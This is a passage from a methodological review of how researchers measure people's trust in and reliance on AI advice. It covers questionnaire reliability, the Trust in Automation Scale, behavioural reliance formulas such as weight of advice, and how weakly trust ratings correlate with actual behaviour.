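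$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of items. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four people answer three items on a 5-point scale:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Person B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Person C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
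| Person D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5 and the variance of the total is 14.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or 0.93. The totals vary so much because the same people score high on every item. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would also be about 5.5, and alpha would be close to zero.

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable, so 0.93 looks excellent, but alpha is calculated only from the answers and doesn't depend on the items' wording. Three statements about relying on the AI would have the same alpha as three about how pleasant it was to use, if people gave the same answers. Neither set of answers would show whether anyone followed the AI's advice.

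A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. For example, a scale could have 12 items in two groups of six that correlate at .7 within each group and not at all between groups. If each item has a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 54, and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 12/54), or about 0.85. A researcher could therefore average two unrelated attitudes and still report good internal consistency.

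Alpha also does not measure consistency over time. It comes from a single sitting, so anything that affects all of a person's answers then, such as a bad mood, will raise it.

A low alpha is a reason for caution, but it can have several causes. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.60 for a trust questionnaire that 20 people answered after trying software that explains an AI's predictions. The questionnaire covered familiarity, predictability, confidence in automation and a general tendency to trust. A person could reasonably score high on one of these and low on another, and an alpha from 20 people is imprecise. Abarca and colleagues advise caution in reading the results.

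### The Trust in Automation Scale

Studies of reliance often use a trust questionnaire as a proxy, most commonly the 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five items are negative: the system is deceptive, it is underhanded, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, and its actions will cause harm. The other seven are positive and concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. None of the items measures whether the person followed the system's advice.

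Jian and colleagues' 2000 paper on the scale met six of 13 guidelines for developing a scale, according to a database of questionnaires at George Mason University. They had tested single words but published full statements, and they didn't report how they turned the words into statements. They also reported no test of measurement reliability or validity. In 2019, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found evidence that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

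Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about −.95 in their data. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a self-driving vehicle and a video of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other. The failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as 50 being bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system".

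The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed grouping of items reproduces the pattern in people's answers. A factor is whatever a group of items has in common. A single factor fitted poorly. Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted much better, but still did not describe the answers closely. One index of fit rose from .887 to .952, just above the researchers' minimum of .95. Another fell from .157 to .103, but they wanted it below .06. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites.

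Given this result, Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring the scale as two averages, one for the seven trust items and one for the five distrust items, with nothing reversed. Many researchers instead reverse the five distrust items and average all 12. For example, a newcomer to a chatbot who has no reason to trust or distrust it might average 2 for both. An experienced user might average 4 for trust and 4.8 for distrust, because the chatbot writes good poems but invents references. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all 12 gives both users a score of 3.67.

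It is less certain that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that mixing positive and negative items can by itself produce two factors, because some people respond differently to negative wording. They defend the distinction partly on theoretical grounds and partly because trust and distrust correlated differently with people's feelings. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust.

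However, a habit of choosing high numbers could create the same pattern. Since no items are reversed, the habit raises all four scores together, which strengthens the positive correlations and weakens the negative ones. Publishing separate scores is still safer, because readers can calculate the combined score from the two averages but not the other way around.

A bigger limitation of the validation, for anyone studying reliance, is that participants only watched videos. They made no decisions with the AI's help, so the study can't show whether people with high scores rely on AI more. The trust items did distinguish the two chatbots, averaging 4.57 for the accurate one and 2.00 for the inaccurate one.

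### The three-item short form

The 12-item scale is too long to use repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, reduced it to three items. These cover a person's confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. They chose them using two earlier studies of 270 people each, based on how well each of the 12 items agreed with the rest of the scale and how well it predicted people's intention to use the AI.

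They then tested the short form in two new studies, with 182 and 180 people. Participants read about a virtual assistant that performed well or badly, or acted with more or less integrity, and completed either the full scale or the short form. Both versions recorded more trust in the better assistant and predicted agreement with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the first of these studies, the standardised coefficient, which would be 0 if trust added nothing to the prediction, was 0.75 for the short form and 0.83 for the full scale.

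These are strong results for predicting stated intentions, but intentions are also ratings. Participants gave both sets of ratings about the same imaginary assistant, on 7-point scales, in the same sitting. Anything that raised one set, including a habit of choosing high numbers, could have raised the other. McGrath and colleagues recommend testing the short form against actual behaviour. Its alpha of 0.97 can't replace that test, because most people should give nearly identical answers to three statements this similar.

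The short form avoids mixing trust with distrust because all three of its items belong to the trust factor. For the same reason, it can't measure distrust and has no backward items to offset acquiescence. Its scores are not directly comparable with 12-item averages. McGrath and colleagues still average all 12 items of the long scale, even though they found two factors. They note that the second factor might come from the wording, and argue that high internal consistency suggests the items measure something similar. Alpha is weak support for that, as the example of two unrelated groups of items shows.

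### Altered versions

Researchers often adapt a published scale and keep its name. Some changes are small, such as replacing "the system" with "the AI". Others change what people are rating. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) applies a ten-item version of the Trust in Automation Scale to explanations, with statements such as "This explanation is reliable". Someone might give an explanation a high score because it accurately shows that the AI is unsure, and could then sensibly refuse to follow the AI.

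Sun and colleagues argue that anyone who changes a scale's response options must validate the scale again, because the measurement error is likely to change. A researcher who turns a 7-point scale into a 5-point one can convert the averages for comparison, but can't assume that the earlier evidence of the scale's quality still applies.

Even a published scale needs checking in new data. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) checks an 11-item trust scale, with the names of the experiment's chatbots inserted. The theory behind the scale describes three kinds of trust, but the check supported only two, so the paper scores two. Scales with "trust" in their names may also measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) concludes that this is true of Jian and colleagues' scale and another that follows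 Lee and See's account of trust. If one study finds that trust predicts reliance and another finds that it doesn't, the reason may be that they used different questionnaires.

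## How reliance is measured from behaviour

Two researchers can report different amounts of reliance from the same record of decisions if they count different decisions or divide by different totals. Anyone comparing self-ratings with behaviour therefore has to choose which measure of behaviour to use.

When people choose between fixed options, a researcher can use up to four facts about each decision: the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer. The measures differ mainly in which of these they use.

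### Formulas for choices

The agreement fraction needs only the advice and the final answer:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI's advice}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The switch fraction also needs the first answer, and it leaves out every decision where the person agreed with the AI from the start:

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{decisions where the person first disagreed with the AI}}$$

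*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both in an experiment in which 249 people answered hard logic questions with an AI's help.

Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was any good. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance do, and in their simplest form they are:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{decisions that follow wrong advice}}{\text{all decisions with wrong advice}}$$

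$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{decisions that reject correct advice}}{\text{all decisions with correct advice}}$$

These simple formulas don't require a first answer, so they also work when people see the advice from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, regard the lack of a first answer as a weakness. A doctor who ends up with the AI's wrong diagnosis may have abandoned the right one because of the AI, or made the same mistake independently. The simple formula counts both cases as over-reliance.

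Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that count only decisions where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the AI was right, and relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right}}$$

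$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is the best score on each. A high relative self-reliance means the person usually resisted bad advice.

### Ten decisions

Suppose a person judges whether ten hotel reviews are genuine or fake, and the AI is right on seven of them. The person's first answers agree with the AI on four reviews, all correctly, and disagree on six. The AI is right on three of those six. Because there are only two possible answers, the person is right on the other three.

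After seeing the AI's advice, the person keeps the four answers that already matched it. They switch to the AI's answer on two of the three disagreements where the AI is right, and on one of the three where it is wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 4 shared answers and 3 switches, out of 10 decisions | 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | 3 switches out of 6 disagreements | 0.50 |
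| Share of all decisions changed | 3 switches out of 10 decisions | 0.30 |
| Over-reliance | 1 of 3 pieces of wrong advice followed | 0.33 |
| Under-reliance | 1 of 7 pieces of correct advice rejected | 0.14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 2 of 3 wrong answers corrected | 0.67 |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 3 right answers kept | 0.67 |

The person started with seven correct answers and finished with eight. The AI had seven, so the person did better with its advice than either did alone.

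Some of these numbers depend heavily on the denominator. The person rejected correct advice once, so dividing by the seven pieces of correct advice gives an under-reliance of 0.14. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all six disagreements, which gives 0.17. Dividing by the three cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right gives 0.33. The switch fraction also depends on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis describe it in their text as the percentage of decisions that people change, which would be 0.30 here, but their formula divides by disagreements, which gives 0.50.

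The two relative measures should be read together, because they add up to 1 for anyone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad. For example, someone who switches on 30% of disagreements, without any idea when the AI is right, will score about 0.30 for relative AI reliance and 0.70 for relative self-reliance. The person in the earlier example has a total of 1.33, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, although six disagreements are too few to rule out luck.

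This check changes the interpretation of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They had about 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half. People who saw the advice without explanations switched to correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. The 72% mostly reflects people keeping their own answers, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people were good at spotting wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a larger but still modest difference.

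### Which number should a rating match?

Suppose the person who judged the ten reviews remembers every decision and then honestly answers "How much did you rely on the AI?" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). On that scale, the agreement fraction of 0.70 corresponds to 3.8, the switch fraction of 0.50 corresponds to 3, and the share of decisions changed, 0.30, corresponds to 2.2.

So the person could reasonably answer 4 if relying on the AI means ending up with its answers, 3 if it means giving way in a disagreement, or 2 if it means changing one's answers because of the AI. A person who carefully considered the advice on all ten reviews might even answer 5, but the table does not measure how carefully anyone considered the advice.

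The relative measures are the least suitable match for self-reported reliance. People usually don't know which advice was correct, so they can't report how often they were right to follow it. A higher score on these measures also doesn't necessarily mean more reliance. Someone who follows the AI every time scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, while someone who follows only its correct advice scores 1 on both. The second person relied on the AI less but judged better when to follow it, and questions about how much people rely on AI don't measure that judgment.

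The choice of measure can also change who counts as the heavier user. Suppose a second person agrees with the AI on eight reviews from the start and switches on the other two. Their agreement and switch fractions are both 1.00, well above the first person's, but they changed only 0.20 of their decisions, compared with the first person's 0.30. If the second person gives the higher rating, the ratings will match the switch fraction but not the share of decisions changed.

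### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, such as a price or a probability, researchers usually measure how far people move towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If someone first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and then revises the estimate to 120, the weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

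The formula separates people who moved towards the AI's advice from people who were already close to it, an advantage that *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out. Suppose two people see advice of 140 and both finish at 138. The weight is 0.95 for someone who started at 100 and 0 for someone who started at 138 and didn't move. The measure is also useful for comparing sources of advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

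The weights people give to advice often cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because people tend to keep their own estimate, split the difference or adopt the advice. The average can therefore be a weight that almost nobody gave. A meta-analysis cited by Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* found an average of 0.39, based mostly on advice from people.

Turning the weight into a yes-or-no measure requires an arbitrary cut-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had people estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, then estimate again after seeing a chatbot's answer. People relied on the chatbot in 79.7% of trials if any real movement towards its number counts as reliance, 60.7% if only moving more than halfway counts, and 32.7% if only adopting the number almost exactly counts.

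The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, even small changes in the answer can produce very large weights. One of Bo and colleagues' participants first guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. That answer could be a typing error or a complete change of mind, but the weight would badly distort an average.

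Researchers handle extreme weights in several ways, each of which can affect the results. Bo and colleagues dropped weights beyond 5 in either direction. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one set of results that includes only advice at least five units from the first estimate, and changes weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Changing negative weights to 0 would give the −69.3 case the same score as someone who ignored the advice and stayed at 600.

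Another approach is to fit a single weight to many estimates at once. The same paper does this by pooling all participants' estimates for each source of advice. Suppose one person completes two rounds. In the first, the advice is 40 away from their initial estimate and they move 20 towards it, a weight of 0.5. In the second, the advice is 2 away and they move 6, a weight of 3. The simple average is 1.75, which suggests someone who habitually overshoots the advice. The fitted weight is 0.51, because the calculation gives rounds with larger gaps much more influence. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) also recommend a regression method in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, partly because ratio formulas cause measurement problems.

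According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, earlier studies found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their first estimate. Two people who are equally open to advice could therefore have different measured weights because one started closer to the AI's number.

### Agreement by coincidence

How often people agree with an AI they ignore depends on how accurate they and the AI are. Suppose there are two options, the person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree by coincidence at a rate of

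$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose a person and an AI independently choose between two options. If each is right 70% of the time, they will agree on 58% of decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82%, so an agreement fraction of 0.82 could mean no reliance at all. Coincidental agreement will be higher still if they tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

The switch fraction avoids most of this problem but has a smaller one, because it can count switches that the AI didn't cause. In a two-option task, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the AI must end up with its answer, even if they only reread the review and thought again. With four options, someone who switched to another answer at random would pick the AI's answer a third of the time. Even with a comparison group that gets no advice, researchers can't tell which of one person's switches were due to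 the AI.

Leaving out the agreements also leaves little data for each person. He and colleagues gave people six questions at a time, with wrong advice on two of them. Each person's relative self-reliance per set therefore depends on at most two decisions, and it is undefined if they first answered both questions incorrectly. Since the questions had four options, the person and the AI could also disagree when both were wrong. These cases count towards the switch fraction but not towards He and colleagues' relative measures. Bo and colleagues also report relative self-reliance, but they include these cases because switching from one wrong answer to another gains nothing.

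### Deciding first, with little at stake

Most of these measures require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so they can understate the AI's influence on people who feel bound by their first answer. Someone with a weight of advice of 0.3 may doubt the AI, or may be reluctant to abandon a number they have just typed.

Bo and colleagues chose the two-stage design because they thought showing the advice at once could make over-reliance look artificially high. They reasoned that people recruited online have little reason to think about a puzzle if the answer is already on the screen. They also paid a bonus for both correct first answers and correct final answers, which gave people some reason to try both times. But He and colleagues note that other researchers have had people decide before seeing the advice in order to reduce over-reliance, so the two-stage design may reduce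 the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

The rewards in these experiments are usually small. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to $0.26, which averaged $0.07. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Such participants lose almost no money by making a mistake or by following the AI without checking, so it isn't obvious whether low stakes make measured reliance too high or too low.

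Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking at higher stakes on a Norwegian television game show, where contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) by estimating quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestants could ask for advice at three points. Their average weight of advice was 0.58, well above the 0.39 in the meta-analysis. The money may not explain the difference, because contestants also chose when to ask for help, the questions were unusually hard, and much of the advice came from family or celebrities in the studio, whom it might have been awkward to ignore. None of the advice came from an AI. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a laboratory figure will hold elsewhere, but it doesn't show what the figure would be for people using AI in their jobs.

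### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in their 22 experiments. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The agreement fraction, the switch fraction and under-reliance each appeared in eight. Only one experiment used weight of advice, and it was the only one in which participants gave numerical values.

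Raees and Papangelis were interested in appropriate reliance, so they excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Those measures are probably more common across research on AI advice than in their review.

They also found three approaches to judging whether reliance is appropriate. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, comparing final decisions with the correct answers. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in also considering the participant's first answer. The other two used a "dominance" view, judging whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

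The three approaches can classify the same decision differently. Suppose a person's initial answer is wrong, the AI gives the same answer, and the person sticks with it. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. The dominance view classifies it as "detrimental reliance". Raees and Papangelis argue for common standards, which seems sensible. Researchers can already publish the number of decisions of each kind, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

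More worryingly, researchers measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance. A warning that scared people into ignoring the AI completely would reduce over-reliance and look like a success if nobody measured under-reliance. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice, including a disclaimer, and found that these generally reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. The disclaimer did help people rely on the chatbot more appropriately on logic questions, but not when they estimated the contents of jars.

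### Open-ended chat

These formulas all assume that the AI gives a recommendation that a person can accept or reject. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain why this assumption often fails for chatbots. A chatbot may argue for both options or decline to choose. A user may find its argument convincing but reject its conclusion. Over a long conversation, the chatbot may influence how the user frames the problem, so there may be no independent first answer to compare with the last one. For something like career advice, there may be no correct answer.

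Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text people keep. One way is to count edits. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave people a draft written by an AI for a scholarly task and compared it with the version they submitted. The comparison uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The units here are tokens, which are words or parts of words:

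$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{number of tokens in the longer text}}$$

If a draft has 100 tokens and someone replaces 20 of them, the similarity is 0.80. This shows how much of the text people changed, which is what *PaperTrail* set out to measure, but not how important the changes were. Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" might reverse the conclusion of a 100-token draft and still leave a similarity of 0.99. Rewording every sentence but keeping all of the AI's ideas will give a low similarity.

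The other way is to compare meaning. For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan from an AI for each event and use as much of it as they liked. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the AI's text and the participant's plan, a method that represents each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The scores in this experiment ran from 0 to 1.

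When people requested the AI's plan, 53% of their own plans had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 5% when they declined it. Those who declined never saw the AI's text, so the 5% is a rough estimate of how often plans for the same event are alike by coincidence. It is rough because people chose whether to request the advice, and those who declined tended to be more confident planners. Without such a comparison, a similarity score, like an agreement fraction, can't distinguish reliance from coincidence.

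Researchers can also record how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 36 people planning trips with a chatbot. Those in the high over-reliance groups typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times, and sometimes edited the text. Copying is easy to count, but it isn't always over-reliance. A careful person might paste everything into a document and check it there, or copy a train timetable that is correct.

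Signs of checking help to separate these cases. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people click on the chatbot's sources and ask follow-up questions. Someone who uses a lot of the output and checks very little may be relying on it too much. *Is That Clear?* (2026) records how often people open sources and how long they spend reviewing each response, but its confirmation button stayed locked for 20 seconds, so the timings can't identify people who would have moved on sooner. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, because an expert may spot a mistake without opening anything, and a person can open a source without reading it.

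A stronger test uses output with errors that the researchers added on purpose or already know about. *Is That Clear?* also measures whether people are willing to use a response unchanged. Of its 540 responses, 360 violated a constraint of the task, so accepting one of those unchanged was a mistake. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people list unusual uses for an object with suggestions from an AI, some of which are impossible. Over-reliance is the number of impossible suggestions in the person's final list. Both methods restore a clear standard of right and wrong, but people in *Tailored to you* knew that there was no penalty for copying suggestions, which may have made them less careful.

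Colombatto and colleagues removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. Participants who had requested the plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who had declined it. The researchers suggest that people who used the AI weren't checking its output closely. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from who chose to ask for help, since confident planners might have declined the plan and thought of the step themselves. Most people in both groups left the step out, so a participant who missed it may have read the AI's plan carefully without noticing the gap.

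## How closely ratings and behaviour agree

Researchers usually compare ratings with behaviour by correlating the two across people. A positive correlation means that people who gave higher ratings tended to rely on the system more. Almost all the published correlations use ratings of trust, and very few studies have compared self-reported reliance with behaviour.

### Trust in older automation

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected correlations between trust and dependence from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Dependence is the field's usual word for reliance. Patton looked for papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence from what people did. The average correlation was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence. Individual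 correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, a journal version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024) concluded that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

Patton criticised the habit of using dependence as a measure of trust, "as if they have a correlation of 1". The review is good evidence against that habit, but its mean correlation of .15 is a rough estimate. It comes from 25 correlations in only ten papers. One paper supplied five of them, two from samples of 360 people and three from groups of 120. The three groups add up to 360, so the table probably counts the same people three times. Those five entries make up about half of all the participants in the table. Averaging the correlations within each paper first, so that every paper counts once, raises the overall mean to about .23.

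The extremes come from very small samples. The correlation of .71 comes from six people in a 1996 paper, which also reported a correlation of −.16 from a sample of six. With so few people, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.24 to .97. Small samples explain some of the spread but not the low average, since excluding samples of fewer than 30 people narrows the range to between −.22 and .45 but leaves the mean at .15.

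Patton also combined different kinds of behaviour. In some studies people chose whether to switch the automation on. In others the automation raised alarms, and researchers separated "compliance" (acting on an alarm) from "reliance", used here in the narrower sense of accepting that all is well when there is no alarm. In one paper with samples of 98 people, trust correlated negatively with compliance (−.22 and −.03) but positively with reliance (.20 and .13). Another paper reported a significant correlation of .31 with reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation with compliance. This omission may have raised the average slightly.

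Trust was more closely related to how often people checked the automation. Patton analysed these correlations separately. The three based on eye movements averaged −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This evidence is weak because two of the three correlations come from the same paper and the third comes from only six people.

The papers behind the main average date from 1992 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. Their questionnaires measured trust rather than reliance, and answers to a direct question about reliance might agree with behaviour more or less closely than the average of .15.

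### Trust in AI advice

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests with modern AI. It uses a questionnaire about trust in one particular piece of health advice. A language model drafted 60 statements, which were cut to ten by automatic screening and then ratings from ten experts. Five concern trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five concern distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

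To test the scale, the researchers gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days, and self-care. They then read advice from an AI model, chose again, and filled in the new scale and several older ones. For 146 people the first choice differed from the AI's, and the researchers recorded whether each of them switched to it. These were the correlations with switching:

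| Questionnaire | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New scale, trust items | .35 | .20 to .49 |
| New scale, distrust items | −.19 | −.34 to −.02 |
| Trust in Automation Scale (12 items) | .24 | .09 to .39 |
| Propensity to trust technology in general | .07 | −.10 to .23 |

A four-item short version did about as well, with .35 for trust and −.14 for distrust.

Kopka and colleagues suggest that a scale written for one situation can explain behaviour in that situation better than a general scale. The table clearly supports this for propensity to trust, which barely correlated with switching. The advantage over the Trust in Automation Scale is less certain. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the two scales were equally good.

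The new scale may also have benefited from its timing, because people rated the advice after deciding whether to follow it. Several items ask how they felt about following it, and someone who has just switched to the AI's choice might reasonably report feeling comfortable with that. The correlation of 0.35 may therefore be partly due to people's decisions influencing their ratings. Even so, it is far below the figures of about 0.8 for McGrath and colleagues' short trust scale in predicting stated intentions.

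Warren and colleagues found a somewhat higher correlation in their fact-checking experiment. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. On average, participants used its verdict for 55% of them. Afterwards they completed a ten-item trust questionnaire, and their scores correlated at .425 with how often they had used the AI's verdict.

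There are at least two possible reasons why this is higher than Patton's average. Four of the ten items are about depending on the AI's information or acting on it, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me", which is close to the choice participants made with the button in the task. The experiment also did not record participants' initial answers, so those who reached the AI's verdict independently could have been counted as relying on it. They also had good reason to rate the AI as competent, so coincidental agreement could have raised both scores.

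Chapter 7 of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of Warren's co-authors, reproduces this study. The thesis renames the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", but its .425 is the same result. The new name doesn't suit most of the items, since six of the ten describe the system as competent, honest or well-intentioned.

Both versions also report that trust and use of the AI's prediction were negatively correlated in each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Combining these groups could not have produced the overall correlation of +.425, because their average trust and average use of the AI were similar. The negative figures may belong to a different analysis, of how often participants said they had used the evidence, where the overall correlation with trust was −.29.

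Other studies of AI advice have found correlations nearer .2. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' trust explained 5.8% of the variance in their weight of advice, a correlation of about .24. The paper also reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance. However, its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so the reported percentages are probably correlations of .24 and −.21. If so, more trusting dermatologists were slightly more likely to switch to correct advice and slightly less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong.

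*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that over-reliance correlated at .22 with a rating of people's relationship with the AI, which included questions about trust, and at −.15 with how much autonomy people felt they had. Feeling autonomous is closer than trust to a judgement about one's own reliance, but its correlation with behaviour was even weaker.

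*Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped decisions by the trust rating each person gave just before deciding, calculated the rate of switching to the AI's answer in each group, and correlated the ratings with those rates. The correlations were about .80 to .95, which appears to contradict the findings above, but they do not show how closely individual ratings matched individual behaviour. One strength of the study is that the decision could not have influenced the rating, because the rating came first.

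Grouping decisions by trust rating can turn a weak correlation into a nearly perfect one. Suppose there are 100 decisions at each rating from 1 to 5, and people switch on 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 of them. The five rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the ratings is 1. Across the 500 separate decisions, the correlation is only .14. A designer could use the five rates to predict what a large group will do, but would learn very little from one person's rating about that person's next decision.

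### Direct questions about reliance

Only one published study seems to have correlated answers to direct questions about reliance with recorded decisions. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave undergraduates at a Chinese university 24 reasoning and information tasks, each with four possible answers. The 228 students with access to ChatGPT first answered each task alone, then consulted it for up to three turns and answered again. They then rated four statements from 1 to 7, including "The AI advice influenced my final answer" and "I relied on the AI explanation when making my final judgment".

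Half of these students also answered three short questions before finalising each answer, such as what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. Ren compared the ratings with whether the final answer matched that recommendation. Task by task, the correlation was .24 for students who only consulted ChatGPT and .51 for those who also answered the questions. Assignment to the two groups was random, so the questions may well have made those who answered them more aware of the AI's influence.

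Ren's correlations are useful but don't show conclusively how well people can report their reliance. Ren recorded students' first answers and counted how often they switched, but calculated the correlations from agreement with ChatGPT, which includes answers students had already chosen before consulting it. The correlations also pool separate tasks, so they don't show how well the ratings would rank students. A student might know exactly which tasks they had relied on ChatGPT for, but give lower ratings throughout than a classmate who relied on it just as much.

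Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Among students who simply consulted ChatGPT, its recommendations were right 66.3% of the time, students followed 62.4% of the wrong ones, and 72.4% of their final answers were correct. These figures are consistent only if students agreed with ChatGPT on about 80% of the tasks, but Ren reports 59%. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to treat .24 or .51 as precise estimates.

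The lack of other studies is surprising, because the data are easy to collect. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues had both a 1-to-5 rating of the AI's influence and 16 decisions from each of 240 people, but reported no correlation between them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) asked people whether they felt they had changed their thinking or followed the AI's hints, and also calculated their switch fractions over 50 tasks. These data are better suited to the comparison, because that many tasks would give a fairly stable measure of each person's behaviour. Researchers who already have both measures could publish the correlation with little extra work, even when it is unrelated to their main question.

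### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of .15 or .40 is hard to interpret by itself. If both measures are normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), it can be turned into a success rate. Suppose a researcher splits people at the median rating and expects those in the upper half to be in the upper half for behaviour too. The proportion for whom this is true is
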